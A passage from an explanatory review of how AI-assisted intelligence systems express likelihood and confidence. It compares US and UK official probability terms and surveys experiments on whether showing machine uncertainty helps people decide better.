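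For each command, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered whether they would use the command often, whether the answer was unnecessarily complex, whether the interaction felt natural, and whether they would need technical help to understand it. Nine more statements covered the interface as a whole.

The participants mostly agreed with the favourable statements and disagreed with the unfavourable ones. The interaction seemed to feel less natural when answers contained more text, but Braines and colleagues think the stock-market scenario or the difficulty of subjective networks could also explain this. They expect people to use "explain" only once, and note that there is no "help" command. They suggest showing the probability tables next to the graph, and leave open whether six commands are enough for an analyst's work.

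They conclude that conversational interfaces are a positive way to interact with such systems. The evidence is thin, because none of the three participants was an intelligence analyst, and the study neither compared the interface with an alternative nor measured any decisions. Readers can also misunderstand a sentence that sounds natural to them, but nobody asked the participants what probability they understood by "very likely" or what they thought "high confidence" was confidence in.

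Some of the test sentences were also faulty. The briefing introduced the format with "low confidence" that Henkel's price is "unlikely" to change, a pair that the triangle doesn't include. The detailed what-if answer starts from the assumption that Porsche's price changes, then gives low confidence that it is somewhat likely to change, although in a working network the assumed change would be certain. Braines and colleagues don't report that any participant noticed either error.

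### Official terms for likelihood and confidence

Intelligence services have their own rules for such sentences. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, sets them in *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended). This directive, known as ICD 203, ties seven likelihood terms to ranges of probability. British Defence Intelligence developed a similar yardstick in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. The current version is in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

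| US term | Range | UK term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

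A US analyst would call Henkel's projected probability of 0.85 "very likely", and a British analyst would call it "highly likely". On NATO's 2016 scale, which *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reproduces, it is only "likely", because "highly likely" starts above 90 per cent. The mock-up's labels differ again, describing Daimler's price as "unlikely" to change at a projected probability of 0.20, which a British analyst would call "highly unlikely". The UK yardstick also has no term for exactly 50 per cent, the projected probability of an opinion with no evidence and an even base rate. A system for allied forces would therefore need to use a separate set of labels for each service or show the number.

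The UK government uses words because numbers can make a judgement look too precise, since most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data. This reason is weaker for a network that calculates its probabilities from counts.

The United States and Britain both treat confidence separately from likelihood. ODNI lets analysts base confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the topic. British analysts choose a rating of High, Moderate or Low after assessing the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is. They also state what remains uncertain, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would increase confidence.

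ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The mock-up's standard sentence contains both, so an American analyst who copied it into a report would break the rule.

A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, released by ODNI in 2024, describes how the rule arose. Senior readers complained about confusing confidence statements, and in 2013 a deputy director of national intelligence ordered separate statements in some of the most important products. ODNI extended this to all agencies in 2015. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already experimented with two scales in 1976, using percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in its sources.

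Using separate sentences did not stop agencies from disagreeing about what confidence levels measure, according to the National Intelligence University. All agencies put most weight on the quality of sources, but some also considered the number and nature of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the risk of deception. Most products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

The university considers it nonsensical to say that an invasion tomorrow is "almost certain" but that the analysts have low confidence in that judgement. The triangle shows why this sounds wrong. With an even base rate, a projected probability of 0.95 requires an uncertainty mass of at most 0.1, which means at least 18 cases. But with a base rate of 99 per cent, the probability can be 0.99 even when the uncertainty mass is 0.7. So an analyst who has seen almost no reports from a peaceful district could reasonably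 be almost certain that nobody will attack it tomorrow.

### When "high confidence" misleads

The peacekeeping force's reports on 18 hostile days also gave the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). In the mock-up's wording, there is high confidence that attendance at the community centre is very likely to be high on a hostile day. Suppose that all the reports came from one paid informant whom nobody has checked, and that the faction has since changed its leader.

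A British analyst would have to consider the weak information base and the volatile situation, and might well rate confidence as Low. The network's label stays at "high" because there are still 18 records. A commander who knows the official meaning of "high confidence" could reasonably assume that somebody had assessed the source.

An analyst can also be confident because of evidence that a network cannot use. If the force intercepts a reliable message telling members to stay at home tomorrow, an analyst might have high confidence that attendance will be normal. A network trained without any intercepts would have no basis for using this one.

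A display could avoid the mistake by giving the probability as about 85 per cent and adding, in a separate sentence, that it comes from 18 recorded days whose sources nobody has assessed. This distinguishes likelihood from evidence and leaves the official confidence rating to the analyst, who can also check the records and their sources.

*Analytic Confidence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) helps to identify what the network's label leaves out. It distinguishes three things people mean by confidence: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information would change the estimate. The network's beta distribution covers the second and third, if its assumptions hold. For the 18 days, the central 90 per cent of the distribution runs from 0.70 to 0.96. Two more hostile days with normal attendance would lower the estimate from 0.85 to 0.77, or from "very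 likely" to "likely" on the US scale. But the distribution does not measure whether the reports are true.

People seem able to tell these meanings apart. In a later version of the paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, inexperienced forecasters consistently did so, and each meaning had its own effect on how national security professionals evaluated decisions. Using a single label for all three removes distinctions that readers could use.

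### How intelligence staff and their readers handle the terms

For *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten senior Norwegian officers who use intelligence, most of them brigadiers or above, and eight intelligence analysts. Most of the officers preferred to receive likelihood in words, though it was unclear how they related the words to the official ranges. They also found it hard to see where confidence ratings came from. One described "a lack of a disciplined approach" to producing and communicating them.

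All the interviewees, both officers and analysts, wanted to know whether further collection and analysis could reduce uncertainty enough to change a decision. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* similarly ask analysts to identify, where appropriate, collection opportunities that would alter their uncertainty. The label "low confidence" doesn't include this information. A subjective network could help provide it, because its Dirichlet strengths show how far new records would move an estimate, but none of the six commands in the mock-up requests it.

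Some of the analysts were wary of another time-consuming layer of analysis, and one group feared that new tools would lead to lower requirements for the people using them. The study can't show how common these views are, because it had few interviewees, all chosen by the researchers from one country. But it records what experienced users say they need, which the Cardiff evaluation could not do.

People who prefer words may still misunderstand them. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people recruited online read an invented intelligence assessment that used NATO's terms. Their interpretations agreed with the official meanings significantly better when the text gave numerical ranges, with or without the words, than when it gave words alone. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and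 intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) found that people understood scales built from their own readings of the terms better than the official US and British scales. Both results favour printing the projected probability next to its label.

Confidence may be harder to convey than likelihood. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, warns that decision-makers may misinterpret how the two are related. With a subjective opinion, it is easy to count the lack of evidence twice. In the opinion (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), the evidence favours the event by two to one, which on its own would suggest a probability of 0.67. Sharing out the uncertainty mass has already lowered this to 0.55, so a reader who sees "low confidence" and lowers "somewhat likely" again will underestimate the probability.

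### AI in British intelligence assessments

The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) to study how analysts should communicate intelligence that comes partly or wholly from AI. For the study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, individually or in groups. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using output from an imaginary but technically plausible classifier.

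The officials examined this output much more critically than they usually do other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to corroborate the results. They generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish why. This suggests that officials using a system like the one Kaplan and colleagues propose might accept the camera's label more readily than the Bayesian network's conclusion about a faction's intentions, even though people can inspect the arrows and tables behind that conclusion.

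Technical knowledge varied widely among officials in the exercise. Some asked how developers had trained and tested the model, while one said "I know so little about AI" and did not feel confident enough to decide. Those with technical expertise led the discussion, leaving others out of parts of it. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend assessments that anyone can read, with technical details available on request. The mock-up's plain and detailed commands follow the same principle, but the details are only the three numbers of an opinion and don't cover the model's testing, training and past use, which officials wanted to know about.

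Hughes and colleagues also propose a way to reflect a model's uncertainty in the official terms. Analysts would summarise technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, as the model's accuracy and its historic consistency. They would then combine those two into one rating of "statistical confidence", which would help them choose a term from the yardstick and write the confidence statement. Readers would usually need to know only that AI had played a part, because the analyst remains responsible for taking its limitations into account.

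This arrangement would stop a network's "high confidence" from reaching a minister as though it were an official rating. But accuracy and consistency describe only a model's past performance. If the marketplace camera had been right 95 per cent of the time, it would keep the same good rating on the day of the unfamiliar dance. The proposal would also need a measure of how well the training data cover the case at hand, which an uncertainty-aware system is supposed to provide.

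Hughes and colleagues asked the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets the British standards, for guidance on describing uncertainty in intelligence that uses AI. The UK government's March 2025 public explanation of its likelihood and confidence terms does not mention AI, so it gives analysts no rule for how a network's uncertainty mass should affect their choice between High, Moderate and Low confidence.

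## Whether people decide better when shown the machine's uncertainty

A confidence rating helps only if it leads people to accept more of a system's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Tomsett and colleagues argued in 2020 that military analysts have unusually little time to learn when to trust a system. Someone who works with one system for months learns where it goes wrong. But an analyst in a coalition formed at short notice may have to use an ally's software with no training in it, on data unlike anything its developers had. The available software may also change as the analyst moves or the network fails. With no experience of the system's errors, the analyst has to judge each answer separately.

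Tomsett and colleagues call this rapid trust calibration and propose that systems support it by giving both an explanation of each answer and an estimate of its uncertainty. In their example, a neural network identifies types of enemy vehicle from a camera feed. The explanation for one label shows that it depends mainly on the vehicle's camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles, and so suspects a mistake. An uncertainty estimate alone might not have revealed the mistake, because the pattern was in the network's training data.

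Later, a vehicle appears with a pattern that the enemy has only just introduced. The network learned its features from other vehicles, so an explanation might highlight something plausible that has no bearing on what this vehicle is. An analyst who saw only the explanation could become more confident in a meaningless label. If the network also reported high epistemic uncertainty, the analyst would know to disregard the label. Tomsett and colleagues admit that the example is contrived. It also depends on the network reporting high uncertainty for the new pattern, which evidential networks often fail to do.

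### Two ways to misplace trust

Automation bias means accepting a computer's output in place of one's own thinking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of disregarding an algorithm that performs better than people do. According to Tomsett and colleagues, people who see an algorithm make mistakes lose trust in it faster than they would in a person who made the same mistakes. Some experiments suggest that only expert forecasters are prone to this aversion, and that lay people tend to favour algorithmic advice.

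A display that made everyone more cautious would reduce automation bias and increase algorithm aversion. Experiments therefore need to measure whether decisions improve, and not only whether trust falls. A simple calculation shows when they can improve. Suppose people follow the machine except in a share *w* of cases that carry a warning, where they decide for themselves. If they are right in a share *h* of those cases and the machine would have been right in a share *a*, overall accuracy changes by

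$$w\,(h-a)$$

If a machine flags 20 per cent of cases as uncertain and is right in half of them, overall accuracy rises by 4 percentage points when people decide those cases instead and are right in 70 per cent of them. If people are also right in only half of them, even perfectly calibrated warnings do not improve accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which displaying confidence did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

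When an analyst faces an unprecedented event, *h* depends on background knowledge that the machine lacks, such as the local experts' knowledge of the ritual dance. Most experiments recruit members of the public and give them the same facts as the machine, so the participants have little chance of doing better than the machine.

The evidence on whether showing uncertainty improves decisions comes from other systems, because the three-person interface evaluation did not measure decisions and the abstract of the analyst case study reports no results on them.

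### An experiment with well-calibrated estimates

The clearest evidence that showing uncertainty helps comes from *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Dallas. The researchers recruited 445 people online and asked them to classify individuals from census, credit and student records. Each person made 40 decisions between two options and learned after each one whether it was right. A third had no help, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of how probable it was.

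The reported test statistics imply that seeing the AI's prediction raised people's accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations, and that also seeing the probability raised it by only another 0.27. The second gain was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). The 148 people who saw the probability were also better at judging when their own answers were right, and they took no longer to decide. Seven of them were more accurate than the AI, compared with two of the 150 who saw only its prediction.

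Marusich and colleagues estimated the AI's uncertainty by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recording how the AI's probabilities varied. They then used the correct answers to check that the estimates were good. They write that using this method without known answers would be "reckless and naive", and that they did not design it for deployment. The experiment therefore shows that people can benefit from good estimates, but not that a deployed system can produce them.

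The estimates showed how sensitive a prediction was to small changes in the case. This sensitivity can be low even where the AI has few relevant examples, so the estimates also did not measure epistemic uncertainty in the sense analysts need. The test cases came from the same data sets as the training cases, and none was chosen to be unfamiliar.

A second experiment, with 600 people, compared a single probability with a display of its spread, using two kinds of chart. Neither the spread nor the type of chart detectably changed accuracy. This result may not count against subjective opinions, because participants had to choose immediately between two answers, and by Pearl's argument the spread should not affect such a choice. An experiment in which people could wait, or pay for more information, would be a fairer test.

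### Unfamiliar cases

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included out-of-distribution inputs. They asked 600 people recruited online to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Four photographs were ordinary, and the other twelve had severe artificial blur, snow or frost. One group had no help. The others saw a neural network's best guess with its probability, its ten best guesses with their probabilities, or a prediction set.

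A prediction set is a list of labels designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, here 95 per cent. The researchers decide how long the lists must be by running the network on pictures with known labels that it did not train on. The list for a new picture is longer when the network is less certain. Zhang and colleagues grouped the difficult distorted photographs by the length of their prediction sets, and the table shows the percentage of correct labels for each group.

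| What people saw | Shorter sets (30 labels on average) | Longer sets (91 labels on average) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23.6 | 52.2 |
| Best guess with its probability | 16.9 | 40.9 |
| Ten best guesses with probabilities | 36.3 | 30.1 |
| Prediction set | 45.1 | 51.1 |

The network's best guess was right for none of the photographs in the first column and a tenth of those in the second. People who saw this guess did worse than people with no AI, even though the display included a probability. The probabilities were badly calibrated on distorted photographs, so this looks like automation bias that they did not prevent.

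Prediction sets nearly doubled accuracy in the first column compared with no AI, but made no difference in the second. On easy distorted photographs, people did worse with a set than with the single best guess, labelling about 80 per cent correctly rather than 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues think reading a long list takes too much effort. They suggest withholding predictions may be better for the hardest unfamiliar pictures.

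The 95 per cent guarantee also depends on new pictures resembling those used to set the length of the lists. For difficult distorted photographs, 90 per cent of the lists included the right label, which is fairly close, but the share could be lower elsewhere. Every photograph also showed an object that the network had a label for. No list of known labels could have included the dance in the marketplace, although an unusually long list might have prompted somebody to look. The distortions hid the objects from people too, so the experiment provides little evidence about scenes that people can see clearly but that are new to the machine.

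In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) varied whether cases resembled the model's training data. For example, a model might be trained on older defendants, then used to help people predict whether younger ones would reoffend. On familiar cases, people assisted by the AI tended to be less accurate than the AI alone. On unfamiliar defendants, they were occasionally slightly more accurate than the AI, and they accepted fewer of its wrong predictions.

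People may notice some unfamiliar cases without a dedicated warning, but not reliably. When asked to identify someone's profession from a short biography, people agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones.

Liu and colleagues also let some participants change the details of a case and see how the prediction changed. In the reoffending tasks, this made people more likely to find the AI's help useful, but it did not make them more accurate. They were more likely to fixate on age and race, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. An explanation that describes the model correctly can therefore still mislead users by reinforcing their biases.

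Researchers are also preparing tests that look more like military work. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes software that identifies targets on a digital map and shows how uncertain each identification is, either with a label or with a dot that reveals more when the user points at it. A simulated operation pauses at decision points so that researchers can assess the user. To test warnings about unfamiliar inputs, such a simulation would have to include targets missing from the software's training data.

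### Whether the source of uncertainty makes a difference

Kaplan and colleagues' proposal depends on people responding differently to uncertainty caused by chance and uncertainty caused by the AI's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). If house prices vary by chance, that affects a buyer's own guess as much as the AI's, so the buyer has no reason to prefer their own. If the AI has seen few similar houses, a buyer who knows the area may do better. Epistemic uncertainty should therefore reduce reliance on the AI more, at least among people with relevant knowledge.

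Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested this with two experiments of 80 people each. Participants estimated a property's price, saw a range that supposedly came from an AI, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{revised estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

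The AI's estimate here is the middle of its range. Someone who starts at $200,000, sees a range centred on $300,000 and settles on $250,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, half the participants read that the range reflected "data uncertainty", meaning chance, and the other half read that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty", meaning too few similar examples. Reliance fell as the range widened in both groups. For a range of plus or minus 50 per cent that excluded the person's first estimate, the fitted model gives a weight of 0.71 for data uncertainty and 0.62 for knowledge uncertainty. This difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

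People also moved less towards the advice when their first estimate fell inside the range. This is a risk with very wide ranges, which include almost any guess and may seem to confirm it.

In the second experiment, half the participants saw only the overall range, while the others also saw a rating of each type of uncertainty from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance on the advice was almost the same, at 0.48 without the ratings and 0.45 with them. Among those who saw the ratings, reliance fell by 0.27 when uncertainty from chance went from "very low" to "very high", and by 0.24 when uncertainty from lack of knowledge did. The difference between the two types was again not significant. When both were very high, at least half of the responses ignored the advice completely.

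These participants had passed comprehension tests on the two types, so confusion about the definitions is an unlikely explanation. But they had little use for the distinction, because they had no special knowledge of the houses and could not ask for more data. The advice was also simulated, and the analysis examined how much participants relied on it, not whether their final estimates were closer to the true prices.

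A larger experiment found a difference in the opposite direction. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs. People relied less on the machine's advice when shown either type of uncertainty than when shown none, but uncertainty from chance reduced reliance more. If analysts reacted the same way, they would discount advice most where their own judgement could help least.

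Professionals seem to want different things from a system depending on whether its uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) describes a survey in which clinicians considered an AI that prescribes drugs. The AI's uncertainty was aleatoric in one scenario and epistemic in the other, although the survey did not use these terms. The share of clinicians who wanted the AI to make no recommendation rose from 15 per cent in the aleatoric scenario to 47 per cent in the epistemic one. The share who wanted a summary of the competing options fell from 71 to 37 per cent. These are stated preferences, and clinicians might act differently with a patient waiting.

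*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested whether explaining the uncertainty helps. About 200 people received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. Their average confidence in their own decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale, and neither this confidence nor their ratings of how much they relied on the AI differed significantly. They were more confident when the AI was more certain, so they did take account of its rating. This is mild evidence against the 2018 claim that an explanation matters as much as the rating, but neither measure covers the main benefit Kaplan and colleagues expected, knowing what to investigate next.

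### Less trust without better decisions

Several studies of AI advice found that statements of uncertainty changed people's attitude to the system more reliably than they improved decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Holstein and colleagues count this study among the positive results because participants' performance also improved. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

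Warning people that an AI's confidence numbers are unreliable does not necessarily improve their decisions. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that people told about an AI's calibration were better at detecting poor calibration. However, they then trusted the poorly calibrated AI so little that they rejected too much good advice, and their decisions were no better overall. An analyst who learns that a network is overconfident on rare events would face the same difficulty, because they would know that a stated 90 per cent is too high but not what the right figure is.

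More detailed displays can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's answers. Marking individual words or fragments of words made people agree with the model more often without making them better at finding its errors. Another display, which marked uncertainty about the relations within an answer, led people to click fewer links and make fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the uncertainty information as a substitute for checking. For an intelligence analyst, this would defeat the purpose of a warning meant to prompt further collection.

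In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) note that researchers are now building systems on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) to support analysts, partly by quantifying and expressing uncertainty. Designers of these systems face the same choices about wording and detail.

### Bayesian networks that people build themselves

BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) produced the largest improvements on intelligence-style problems, although it does not warn about unfamiliar inputs. It helps a group build a Bayesian network from its members' knowledge. Delphi is a method of anonymous group discussion in which a facilitator passes comments between members, who can then revise their answers. BARD also provides training, report templates and automatically generated text that explains the network. IARPA, the US intelligence community's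 research agency, funded it as one of four competing approaches to better analysis.

IARPA's test of the four approaches ended early because too many volunteers dropped out, so the BARD team ran an experiment with paid participants, described in *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020). Of the 256 participants, 58 worked alone with Google's office software and the rest worked in 25 teams using BARD. Over five weeks, they solved three problems that combined calculations with tempting fallacies.

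One problem, about a cyberattack, required participants to combine pieces of evidence that were not independent. The same difficulty arises at the community centre when several attendance reports come from one informant. People tend to get such problems wrong even when they have all the figures. A Bayesian network does the calculation for them, provided its arrows correctly show which pieces of evidence depend on each other or on a common source.

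On the three problems, BARD teams scored 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations higher than individuals, based on the spread of the individuals' scores. This is far larger than the 0.27 gain from Marusich and colleagues' display, though the two figures come from different tasks and scores. The experiment compared teams of about eight people with individuals, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the networks. An earlier experiment, in which individuals used BARD to build networks, found an effect of 0.8.

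These results are evidence for structured reasoning but not for warnings about unfamiliar observations. The problems supplied exact probabilities so that each would have an undisputed correct answer. Participants did not have to estimate a probability table from a few records or decide whether a new case resembled those records. BARD includes tools for recording uncertain probabilities, but the experiment did not test them. The results do suggest that analysts could benefit from a Bayesian network even if they never looked at its uncertainty masses.

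### The cost of frequent warnings

Most warnings about rare events will be false alarms. Suppose a camera takes 10,000 pictures, of which 10 are unfamiliar. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, the deep ensemble gave an unfamiliar picture a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one about 82 per cent of the time. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flags 10 per cent of the familiar pictures (about 1,000) would catch about half of the unfamiliar ones (about 5).

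The analyst would then receive about 1,000 warnings, of which five would be genuine. At one minute each, checking them would take nearly 17 hours, or more than three hours for every unfamiliar picture found. This could be worthwhile if one of the five showed preparations for an attack. A stricter threshold would reduce the checking time but miss more of the unfamiliar pictures.

People may also stop paying attention. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research on hospital software in which large numbers of recommendations caused "alert fatigue" and sharply reduced acceptance. It also describes a field study of radiologists who used AI tools in three departments. In two of them, the radiologists found it so burdensome to reconcile the AI's results with their own judgement that they stopped using those results.

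Wolczynski and colleagues tested an AI that sometimes withholds its advice. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions without learning whether any were right. One group received advice on every decision. The other group received advice on only some decisions and knew that the AI advised selectively. The researchers chose at random which decisions got no advice and kept the quality of the advice the same in both groups, so any difference in acceptance came from how people reacted to the AI withholding advice.

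People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance were more likely to accept the AI's advice when it advised on only some cases. They apparently found this less tiring, and their acceptance declined less over time than when the AI advised on every case. People who thought they knew little about finance tended to accept less of the advice when it was selective. The AI withheld advice at random, so the experiment does not show what happens when it withholds advice on unfamiliar cases. Participants also judged their own expertise, so the results may not apply to professionals.

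If the result carries over to intelligence work, analysts might welcome a system that stays silent on unfamiliar observations when they know the region well, but lose trust in it when they move to a region they know less well. The system would also need to show whether it is silent because it doesn't recognise an observation or because it has nothing to report, since an analyst who confused the two would miss the event that the network could not recognise.
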